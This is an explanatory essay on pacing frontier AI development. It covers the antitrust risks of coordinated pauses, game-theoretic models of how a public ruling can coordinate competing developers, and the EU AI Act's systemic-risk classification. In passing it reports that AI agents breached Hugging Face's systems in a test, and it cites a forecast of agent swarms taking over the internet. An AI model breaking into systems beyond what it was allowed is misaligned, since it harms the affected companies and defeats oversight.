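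Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, since the potential harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal agencies choose not to.

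The legal risk depends on how the developers arrange the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed that a developer should stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then stop work on similar models. The paper described four versions of this plan. According to Felstead's analysis, their legal risks are very different.

| Version of the pause | Antitrust risk |
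|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree with one another to pause | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| Each developer contracts with the same auditor, whose tests trigger the pauses | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still holds back another's products |
| The law requires developers to pause | Largely disappears, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

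Firm commitments, verification and penalties would make a pause more effective. They would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Companies can share some safety information with little antitrust risk. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) stated that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats, such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a guide for companies, likens these exchanges to AI developers sharing incident reports, model vulnerabilities or malicious uses. It describes more antitrust risk in discussions of model capabilities, release dates and deployment conditions. Developers would have to discuss those subjects to agree on a threshold and on what to do when a model crosses it.

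### The request for legal cover

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for help with this problem in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, rather than stopping, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He proposed starting with independent evaluators inside each company, then having developers in democratic countries coordinate, and eventually including other countries.

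Developers could coordinate through shared capability thresholds. In an example from Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a model that could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate would have to pass specified checks before its developer could continue. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and suggested "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" to support them.

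Federal officials didn't like the idea of an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a way for established companies to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested existing law was adequate but offered to meet with any lab that had a concern. His department was reportedly considering new guidance. Mondaq notes that guidance controls only how the agencies enforce the law, though it may persuade a court in a private case.

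By 7 October, the companies had gone on to approach Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption for a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Amodei had sought a narrower waiver, and even that met resistance from lawmakers and some smaller technology companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing law was enough.

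On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had unlawfully agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The Next Web's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs relied almost entirely on public statements and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. They presented the questions about a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating. The allegations are unproven, but they give other executives a reason to hesitate before asking for permission.

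### How far voluntary coordination has gone

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking for a way to pace development. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the acceleration he expected to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but employees can't commit their employers to anything.

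In September, chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support for Amodei's proposal, and Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to embed outside evaluators, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei said the evaluators would have desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same access as internal risk staff, and could publish their findings. Altman also said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and the company's policy chief confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

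The evaluator pledge was relatively easy to match because each company can carry it out without an agreement and neither has to delay a product. Embedded evaluators could show competitors whether a company follows its own safety framework. But they would not give the companies a common threshold, and a critical report would not oblige anyone to stop.

### The case against an industry-wide slowdown

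Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that AI firms "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Recent conduct partly supports him. OpenAI paused some training on its own after its agents breached Hugging Face. In a November post quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But each company chose when to stop and for how long, and short delays are weak evidence that a developer would hold back for a year while a competitor took its customers.

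Other critics doubt the urgency. Amodei predicted that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. The criticism of the forecast is fair, although the agents did break into a real company's systems.

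The newspaper also suspects that Anthropic wants governments to raise its competitors' costs by imposing on them a burden Anthropic has already accepted. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a "ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* (2026) argues that new companies would struggle most to afford the rules. The effect on small competitors is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow. But a sincere developer facing a collective action problem would also want its competitors bound, so the request alone is poor evidence of Amodei's motives.

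President Trump rejected the slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. If Chinese developers didn't slow down, an American agreement would have the same weakness as one company's pause, because the Americans would lose ground to competitors outside the agreement.

### What an outside ruling could supply

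In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In his September essay, he called regulation of all American frontier developers the most effective way to pace them, because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

A designated authority could apply one threshold and one test to every developer. If it ruled that a model was over the threshold, a competitor with an equally capable model could expect the same ruling. Neither developer could then interpret the results generously, release its model first, and give the other an excuse to follow.

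How well a ruling protects developers from antitrust liability depends on its legal force. If a statute required developers to stop at a threshold, they could all obey without conspiring. A ruling under a voluntary scheme such as Executive Order 14409 would protect them less, because a promise to one another to follow it would still be an agreement between competitors. But each developer could decide independently to follow the ruling, which Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't prohibit. If the authority published its ruling, developers could all use the same threshold without negotiating it.

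In another essay from June, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic argued that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". Developers are badly placed to adjudicate. A company that declares a competitor's model too dangerous stands to gain that competitor's customers, and one that clears it may hope for the same leniency later. A public authority also has biases, but it doesn't sell a competing model. If it had access to several companies' confidential results, it could also check whether competitors have strong safeguards, which Anthropic needs to know to keep its promise to match them.

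## How a public ruling coordinates competitors

An authority that can't punish anyone may still change what developers do, because each developer's best choice depends on what it expects the others to choose. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how this can happen in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people in New Haven where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City with no prior arrangement. More than half named Grand Central Station, and almost everyone named noon. Other places would have served just as well, but Grand Central was what Schelling called a focal point, an option people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

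A third party can create a focal point deliberately. Schelling imagined a junction where the traffic light has failed and a bystander steps into the road to direct the cars. The bystander has no authority and can't fine anyone. But if a driver sees the bystander wave another car through, and knows that the other driver saw it too, they have good reason to stop, because the other car is now more likely to come. This works even if the drivers don't respect the bystander, as long as they want to avoid a collision.

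The legal scholar Richard McAdams applied this idea to law in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000). He imagines a country with no custom about which side of the road to use. If the government announces "Drive on the right" without attaching a penalty, people will probably do so, because each now expects the others to. McAdams thinks this also works in disputes where the parties want different things, provided they both want to avoid some outcome. For example, two neighbours may both claim the same strip of land, but each would rather lose it than fight over it.

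In *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, Myerson puts the same idea in terms of equilibria, which are outcomes in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. In one of his examples, strangers sitting in a circle each write down a name. If all the names match, the person named gets $200 and everyone else gets $100. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. Everyone writing the same name is an equilibrium, whichever name it is, so the players have no obvious way to choose. Then someone walks in, puts a crown on one player's head and leaves. The players may well all write that player's name, although the crown hasn't changed the payments.

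Myerson's arbiter can coordinate players as the crown does, without any power to compel them. If the arbiter recommends an equilibrium and each side expects the other to follow it, both do best by following it. This works only if the recommended outcome is an equilibrium. If players instead earned $100 each time anyone wrote their name, they would all write their own names and ignore the crown. Whether a ruling on an AI model can work without penalties therefore depends on the developers' payoffs.

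### If each developer would hold back when the other does

Suppose two developers have similar models that may be dangerous, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to release its model. The numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to a developer, counting both its profits and its wish to avoid a disaster.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 (rival gets 4) | 0 (rival gets 3) |
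| Developer releases | 3 (rival gets 0) | 2 (rival gets 2) |

This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers to hold back if the other does and to go ahead if the other does not. Both developers like mutual restraint best. But mutual release is also an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to release gets 2 by releasing and 0 by holding back.

Let q be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4q on average, and releasing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which simplifies to 2 + q. Holding back is better when

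4q > 2 + q, or q > 2/3.

A developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back will release its model, because releasing is worth 2.5 and holding back only 2. If a public ruling then places models of this kind over the threshold, the developer might raise its estimate to 80%. Holding back is now worth 3.2 and releasing 2.8, so it holds back. The ruling changed only what the developer expects of its rival, since it imposed no fine and didn't make the model more dangerous.

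A developer can't rely on its rival's good intentions alone, because the rival might misjudge its own model. Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, a review of two books on why people obey the law, notes that restraint in an assurance game collapses if the other side is too likely to choose wrongly. With the payoffs above, that happens when the chance of a wrong choice exceeds one in three. If a well-meaning rival has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing its model, a developer must be at least 83% sure that the rival means well, because 0.8 × 0.83 gives roughly the two-thirds chance of restraint it needs. An official ruling reduces this problem by replacing developers' separate judgements with a single one.

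Restraint is harder with more rivals. If a release by any of four rivals would spoil the outcome, and each is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is 0.9^4, or about 66%, just under the probability the developer needs. A ruling they all see can raise all four probabilities at once.

The same mechanism can also lead developers to follow a bad ruling. If the authority wrongly rules that a dangerous model is under the threshold, each developer will expect the others to release and will do the same, so each will get a payoff of 2 instead of 4. Myerson makes a similar point about fairness when he says that people might defer to a bully for ever simply because everyone expects everyone else to.

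### If the developers want different thresholds

Developers may agree that they need a common threshold but disagree about which one. Suppose Developer A has built its tests around a model's hacking ability, and Developer B has built its tests around expected harm. If both adopt the same threshold, the developer whose tests already use it gets a payoff of 3 and the other gets 2. If they adopt different thresholds, neither can predict where the other will stop, and both get 0.

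Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after an example of a couple who want to go out together but prefer different entertainment. Each developer would insist on its preferred threshold only if the other gave way. Without guidance, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to choose at random, picking its preferred threshold 60% of the time. B's expected payoff is then the same for the ability threshold (0.6 × 2 = 1.2) and the harm threshold (0.4 × 3 = 1.2). A is likewise indifferent between the two.

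The developers match if both choose the ability threshold (0.6 × 0.4) or both choose the harm threshold (0.4 × 0.6), which happens 48% of the time. They mismatch the other 52% of the time, so each gets only 1.2 on average overall. If an authority chooses the ability threshold, B gets 2, which is more than it averaged without a ruling, even though B preferred the harm threshold. Even if the authority chose by tossing a coin, each developer would get 2.5 on average.

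The loser, B, needs more reassurance than the winner, A. B does better by following the ruling only if it thinks A is more than 60% likely to follow it, whereas A needs just 40% confidence that B will. The authority should therefore give priority to convincing the loser that the winner will comply, which is probably easier than convincing the winner that the loser will.

Because the winner gets more, each developer has a reason to influence the choice. Rasmusen describes a similar contest over the official definition of "organic" lettuce. All producers benefit from having one definition, but each wants the government to choose the one it already meets. Such lobbying doesn't show that a developer would defy an unfavourable ruling.

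### If releasing always pays

A ruling alone does not produce restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, where each developer does better by releasing whatever the other does. Suppose each developer gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both release. If only one releases, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Releasing then raises a developer's payoff from 3 to 4 if its rival holds back, and from 0 to 1 if its rival releases. Even if a ruling convinces a developer that its rival will hold back, the developer still expects more from releasing (4) than from holding back (3).

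The authority could instead impose a penalty. Releasing always gains a developer 1, so the expected penalty has to be more than 1. A fine worth 5 would be enough if the developer had a 30% chance of paying it (an expected penalty of 1.5), but not if the chance were 10% (0.5).

Repeated play can also sustain restraint, because a developer that releases today may lose its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. It is lower if the developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose each developer holds back until the other breaches the arrangement, and releases in every round after that. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). A breach is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

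3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3.

With a discount factor of one half, restraint is worth more than a breach (6 against 5), but with a discount factor of one fifth, a breach is worth more (4.25 against 3.75).

Repetition doesn't guarantee restraint, since permanent release by both developers is also an equilibrium. The developers must also agree on what counts as a breach. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, give the example of an overfished bay. Limiting the number of licences, the catch or the fishing days might save the fish, but the residents can't tell who is cheating unless they settle on one of these limits. A ruling can supply the definition of a breach for AI models.

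Without a common definition, an honest developer may release a model that is under its own threshold, only for its rival to consider the release a breach and retaliate. If there is a probability m in each round that such a misunderstanding ends the cooperation, the condition for restraint becomes

δ × (1 − m) ≥ 1/3.

With a discount factor of one half, restraint survives only if the chance of a misunderstanding is no more than one in three per round. Developers word their thresholds so differently that misunderstandings are a real danger. A ruling that makes them less likely can preserve restraint without adding any penalty, although the deterrent to a breach is still the fear of losing the rival's cooperation.

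### Testing the theory in the laboratory

If McAdams is right, an announcement alone should change behaviour when people need to coordinate, but not in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler (2005) began with a hawk-dove game, in which each player either insists or yields. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets $2 and the other gets nothing. If both yield, they get $1 each, and if both insist, they lose $1 each.

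The working-paper version, McAdams and Nadler (2003), describes an experiment with 103 undergraduates, eight of whom served as "leaders" instead of playing. The others played about nine rounds, never against the same opponent twice. Some groups received no message. In other groups, a spinner or a leader indicated before each round which player should insist and which should yield. The experimenters chose some leaders at random and others by a quiz about a recent election. They told all the players they could ignore the message.

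With no message, 51% of choices matched what a message would have recommended, about the rate expected by chance. The figure rose to 65% with the spinner, 74% with a random leader and 76% with a leader who had won the quiz. All three increases were statistically significant. Messages to yield worked about as well as messages to insist, which matters for rulings that disappoint some of the parties.

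The quiz-chosen leader also did significantly better than the spinner, but not detectably better than the random leader. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a more qualified authority coordinates people better, though winning a quiz is a weak form of authority.

Pairs coordinated less often than the 76% rate at which individual players followed the message. If the two players in a pair chose independently, both would follow the message in 58% of cases and both would defy it in 6%, so they would avoid a mismatch about 64% of the time, compared with 50% without a message. The experiment tested each type of message in only two sessions, so differences between the groups could explain some of the measured effect.

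Unlike the spinner experiment, the 2008 experiments mentioned law, and they also compared each coordination game with a prisoner's dilemma. In one, 361 adults recruited online imagined a dispute over a stolen cat that another person had bought in good faith. Each side had to insist on keeping the cat or give in, without knowing the other's choice. In the hawk-dove version, if both insisted, the cat would go to a distant shelter and might die. In the prisoner's dilemma version, it would go to a responsible new owner. Some participants learned that the law favoured the other person, but that neither side could afford to sue and the police and courts would take no action.

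In the other experiment, 92 law students negotiated an imaginary contract. Each student and the other party preferred different remedies for a broken contract, and they would have no deal unless their final proposals matched. In the coordination version, each side preferred any deal to none, while in the prisoner's dilemma version, each preferred no deal to one with the other side's remedy. The legal rule was a default that the parties could replace with their own remedy.

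| Dispute and game | Insisted without a legal rule | Insisted when the rule favoured the other side | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, hawk-dove | 44% | 27% | 17 points |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% | 2 points |
| Contract, battle of the sexes | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% | 12 points |

In both experiments, the fall was bigger in the coordination game than in the prisoner's dilemma, as the theory predicts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages. For the cat, the difference between the two falls wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.12). For the contract it was significant, but each version had only about 23 students, so a few different answers could have changed the result. Law students may also pay more attention to default rules than other people do.

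In the cat dispute, the law made almost no difference to the 97 participants who said they chose what they deserved, even when insisting might have killed the cat. A ruling might likewise have little effect on a developer convinced that it is unjust.

None of these games closely resembles deciding whether to release an AI model. The players made simultaneous, one-off choices for small or imaginary stakes, whereas companies can watch one another, lobby and change course. The hawk-dove players also needed to make opposite choices, while developers want to make the same one. An experiment by Bohnet and Cooter, which McAdams and Nadler describe in the 2003 paper, is closer to the assurance game. The researchers raised the payment for the less cooperative choice by 20 cents but added a 10% chance of a 200-cent "punishment", so its average value stayed the same. Significantly more people cooperated.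 However, the word "punishment" may have made some participants feel that the choice was wrong, and others may have disliked the gamble.

### What the ruling must make public

The effect depends on the ruling being common knowledge, meaning that every developer knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Informing each developer separately is not enough. Suppose the authority privately tells each of two developers in the assurance game that its model is over the threshold. If one developer sees only a 60% chance that its rival was also told, and expects the rival to release otherwise, it can be at most 60% confident that the rival will hold back. It needs to be more than 67% confident to hold back itself, so it releases its model.

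Even if the first developer knows that both letters arrived, it may see a 40% chance that its rival doubts whether anyone else has one and will therefore release. It can then again be at most 60% confident that the rival will hold back. A public announcement removes these doubts because each developer can see that the others have heard it.

A ruling loses most of its focal effect if it is secret. It can still work through penalties, since a developer that fears a fine will obey whether or not its rivals know about the ruling. Announcing that a model is over a secret threshold helps only partly, because competitors learn where that model stands but not how close their own models are. The classified American benchmark has this weakness. As with the American encryption rules, the authority can keep its methods secret as long as it publishes the threshold, the decision and the date it takes effect.

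One experiment suggests that private messages can have more effect than this reasoning implies. Schotter and Sopher had people play one round of a battle of the sexes game, then send private advice to the players who replaced them. McAdams and Nadler report that the advice strongly influenced the new players, even though it was not common knowledge. Perhaps they guessed that their opponents were getting similar advice. Developers with reliable informal contacts might coordinate in the same way, but this would break down more easily than coordination based on a public announcement.

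The threshold must also be clear enough that everyone reads it the same way. If a ruling said only that "highly capable" models are over the threshold, developers would disagree about as much as they did before. The ruling also should not have to compete with another focal point. McAdams and Nadler note that existing habits often compete in this way, because people expect others to go on as they always have. A developer's own safety framework could also compete with the ruling if other developers already plan around it.

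The ruling needs to come from a single authority whose decision is final. When Myerson's arbiter tosses a coin to decide who wins, the toss coordinates the parties only if the loser can't demand another toss from a different arbiter. Myerson suggests that people could even choose the authority by a chess tournament, provided they all understand who won, so it doesn't have to be the wisest available. It also helps if people have followed the authority's earlier rulings, because they will then expect others to follow the next one.

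### The objection that coercion does most of the work

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer is sceptical of theories like McAdams's. His book *The Force of Law* (2015) opens with "Law makes us do things we do not want to do", and argues that most people won't change their behaviour without the threat of coercion. In Rasmusen's account, Schauer would add that where coordination is enough, the state is often unnecessary. Drivers would develop a custom about which side of the road to use, and an industry association could define organic lettuce. By the same reasoning, AI developers who only needed a common threshold could adopt one published by a trade body.

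Rasmusen argues that people expect others to follow the government's choice, which gives the government an advantage over private bodies. Expectations can also outweigh penalties. If everyone else were driving on the left, a sensible driver would do the same and accept a ticket for it. Rasmusen still agrees with Schauer that coercion is the main force behind law, but attributes a considerable part of law to coordination and other uses.

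McAdams had already conceded much of this. In 2000 he wrote that he was claiming only that scholars shouldn't ignore the expressive effect of law, not that it was more important than sanctions. In their 2008 paper, he and Nadler similarly accepted that other causes of compliance usually matter more. They based their positive case on the experiments, in which the rule changed behaviour even though nobody would enforce it. International courts, which can seldom enforce their judgments, provide some evidence from outside the laboratory.

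Part of the disagreement is about what "coercion" means. Schauer counts loss of reputation and exclusion from cooperation as coercion. By that definition, a developer is responding to coercion if it holds back in a repeated prisoner's dilemma because its rival would otherwise retaliate, even if no official threatens it. In the assurance game, however, a developer that trusts its rival to hold back doesn't need a threat, because mutual restraint is the outcome it likes best.

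In practice, penalties and expectations reinforce each other. If the authority in the assurance game adds an expected penalty of 1 for releasing, a developer gets 2 from releasing alone and 1 if both release. Holding back is then better when 4q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 1/3. The penalty is too small to deter a developer that is sure its rival will release, but it halves how confident each developer must be that the other will hold back. Expectations also make penalties easier to enforce because, as Rasmusen observes, a state can easily deal with one offender when everyone else obeys, but is helpless if nobody does.

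### Which game are developers playing?

*Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma* (McAdams, 2008) warns against the habit of assuming that people face a prisoner's dilemma. People often assume this about AI developers, as an Axios headline did in 2026. McAdams found more than 3,000 law review articles that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma but, according to Rasmusen, counted only 246 mentions of three coordination games. McAdams thinks the prisoner's dilemma attracts lawyers because it gives a single prediction and makes the case for legal sanctions unusually strong. People who already favour enforceable AI rules may find it attractive for the same reason.

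The main question is what a developer would do if it were certain that its rivals were holding back. It would hold back too in an assurance game, but release its model in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's promise to match competitors' precautions, if all of them have contained the risk, is weak evidence of an assurance game, since a company loses little by describing itself as willing to cooperate. Several developers have shown restraint at the same time, which is somewhat better evidence, although it could also reflect fear of lawsuits or regulation.

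The answer may change with the commercial stakes. In the assurance game above, a developer that releases alone gets 3. If that payoff rises to 3.5, the developer needs to be 80% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 67%. At 3.9 it needs to be about 95% confident, and above 4 the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which no amount of confidence makes holding back worthwhile. A developer that expects one model to win it a lasting lead could reach that point even if it has held back less valuable models before.

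Competitors may also have different payoffs. If one developer would release regardless of what the others do, a rival that would have preferred mutual restraint will also release once it realises this. Amodei's argument that regulation would cover unwilling companies suggests he thinks some companies would do this. In that case, a public ruling without penalties could coordinate the willing developers only if the unwilling one were too weak to matter to them.

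Conversely, players in what looks like a prisoner's dilemma may really want to cooperate. In an experiment by Tyran and Feld, which McAdams and Nadler also describe, people decided whether to contribute money to a group. When the group had voted for a small deduction from those who withheld, contributions were three times as high as without a deduction, even though withholding still paid better. The same deduction had no such effect when the experimenters imposed it. McAdams and Nadler suggest that many players were willing to contribute if others did, and took the vote as a sign that others would. If developers are similar, a threshold they have publicly supported may coordinate them better than one imposed on them.

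Developers can hold back together and then release together in either an assurance game or a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so observing that pattern would not show which game they are playing. The difference would appear if a developer came to care much less about the future, for instance because it believed the next release would decide the whole competition. Its discount factor might then fall below one third, and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, fear of retaliation would no longer be enough to make it hold back. In an assurance game, it would still hold back if it trusted its rivals to do so.

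Internal documents and interviews could provide more direct evidence. McAdams and Nadler suggest asking the parties to a dispute whether they would rather give in than have neither side give in, and whether they expect the other side to follow the law. Researchers could similarly ask AI developers how they rank the four outcomes and whether a ruling changed their forecasts of what competitors would do. Outside evaluators with access to release plans could check the answers against what the companies decided at the time. The strongest evidence would be a developer cancelling a planned release after a public ruling that carried no penalty, because it now expected its competitors to hold back.

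## How the European Commission classifies a model

The European Union's AI Act sets a public threshold and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, penalise developers. The Commission acts through its AI Office and decides which general-purpose models, those that can perform many different tasks, count as models with systemic risk. The Act's definition of systemic risk, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, can spread widely, and significantly affect the EU market through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society.

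In a hypothetical example, a developer called Northlight plans to train a model, Heron, with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it in the EU.

### Two routes into the class

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two ways a model can enter the class. A model belongs if it has "high impact capabilities", judged by suitable technical methods, including benchmarks. The Commission can also designate a model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that qualify the first way.

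Under the first route, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, so it presumes that Heron does. A model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would still belong to the class if tests showed the same capabilities, and its developer would have the same duty to report it.

The Act doesn't give a benchmark score to match the compute figure. The Commission's research service coordinated six reports on how to categorise models (European Commission, 2025), and the Commission promises more detail on classification in its guidance. Without an official score, a developer whose model was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP has to judge for itself whether the model is capable enough to report.

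### Notification and rebuttal

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, Northlight must notify the Commission within two weeks of Heron meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Training at a steady 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day would take 100 days and pass 10^25 FLOP on day 50. But Northlight knows the total compute as soon as it settles its training plan, so the two weeks probably start then, before there is a finished model to test.

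With the notification, Northlight may argue that Heron is an exception because its specific characteristics mean it presents no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines require Northlight to base this argument on the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). Northlight could argue, for example, that an inefficient training method left Heron well behind the leading models. Citing good filters on its public chatbot would probably be a weaker argument, since filters don't change what the underlying model can do.

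Notifying the Commission before training makes a rebuttal harder, because Northlight would have no test results for Heron and would have to rely on forecasts or on results from smaller versions. Article 52 lets a developer submit arguments "with its notification" and doesn't mention later evidence. It would be sensible for the Commission to accept test results when they arrive. Compute is a convenient threshold because it gives early warning, but a developer that notifies early couldn't use its best evidence if the Commission refused later results.

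Northlight bears the burden of proof. If it does not substantiate its arguments well enough, the Commission must reject them, and Heron counts as a model with systemic risk. If the Commission accepts the arguments, Heron is not classified as one. Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision.

The burden of proof can decide the outcome when tests are inconclusive. Suppose the Commission treated a 50% success rate on a simulated network attack as a sign of systemic risk, and required 95% confidence from whichever side bore the burden. The Act specifies neither figure. With a result like Mythos Preview's three successes in ten runs (an interval of 7–65%), neither side could prove its case. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then stay in the class because its developer would bear the burden, while one trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP would stay out because the Commission would bear it.

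### Duties while the Commission decides

Article 52 does not suspend Northlight's duties while the Commission considers its arguments, so the company should plan to comply as soon as Heron meets the condition. Some of these duties apply to every general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

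Systemic risk adds further duties. Northlight must evaluate Heron, try to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, notes that developers who release a model under an open licence normally have fewer duties, but not if the model carries systemic risk. Northlight therefore couldn't avoid the duties by publishing Heron's weights. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but Heron is too new to qualify.

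Northlight could demonstrate compliance by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed. More than twenty companies have signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Designation by the Commission

If Northlight failed to report Heron and the Commission found out, the Commission could still designate the model. It can also designate models below the compute threshold. Suppose Northlight trains a smaller model, Wren, with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and 50,000 European businesses register to use it. The presumption doesn't apply to Wren, so the Commission would need to justify a designation using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

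The European Commission says those criteria include capability test results, the number of users, how easily the model scales and which tools it can use. Wren has five times the 10,000 registered business users that Annex XIII mentions. The Commission could therefore argue that Wren's impact equals that of the most advanced models even if its abilities are ordinary. To learn something about its own model from the ruling, a competitor would need to know whether the Commission had relied on Wren's abilities or its reach.

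The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. *Article 90* allows the panel to issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must state the facts and its reasons. Article 52 mentions only alerts about concrete risks, but this probably makes little practical difference because the Commission can act without an alert.

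The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. Any member may start preparing an alert, but a majority of the panel, 31 of the 60 experts, must vote to issue it. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its investigative and corrective powers. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start only when the alert is complete. It can also close the alert without taking action.

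The panel has limited access to confidential evidence. If it wants the Commission to request documents from a developer, a third of its members must support the request and the AI Office must find it necessary and proportionate. A majority of the panel could therefore suspect that Wren was dangerous but lack the test results to make a strong case.

### Reassessment and the public list

Six months after a designation, Northlight could ask the Commission to reassess Wren. Northlight would need to give objective, detailed reasons that had arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but may decline to reassess. If it does reassess and keeps the designation, Northlight must wait another six months before asking again.

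Article 52 gives this right only to developers of designated models. On a literal reading, Northlight could therefore ask for a reassessment of Wren, but not of Heron, which entered the class through the presumption. The Commission might still look at new evidence about Heron, but Article 52 doesn't oblige it to consider a second request.

The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. The list should include models classified by either route, so Heron and Wren would both appear on it. Article 52 doesn't require the Commission to publish its reasons for including a model or for accepting a rebuttal.

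### The powers behind a classification

Northlight may still sell a model that the Commission has classified as having systemic risk. The AI Office gets involved in sales only if Northlight neglects its duties or the model poses a serious risk. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers designed to escalate:

- Under Article 91, the AI Office can demand documents and information from a developer.
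- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, for example because the documents left questions open or the panel issued an alert.
- Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before demanding access or corrective measures. If Northlight offered to fix a serious risk, the Commission could make that promise legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by offering commitments.

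The Commission can demand much more access for its evaluators than private auditors usually get. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access that employees have. It can also make Northlight switch off logging, so that the company can't watch how the evaluators test Heron. Any outside expert the Commission appoints must be independent of Northlight, which may object if it thinks the expert is not.

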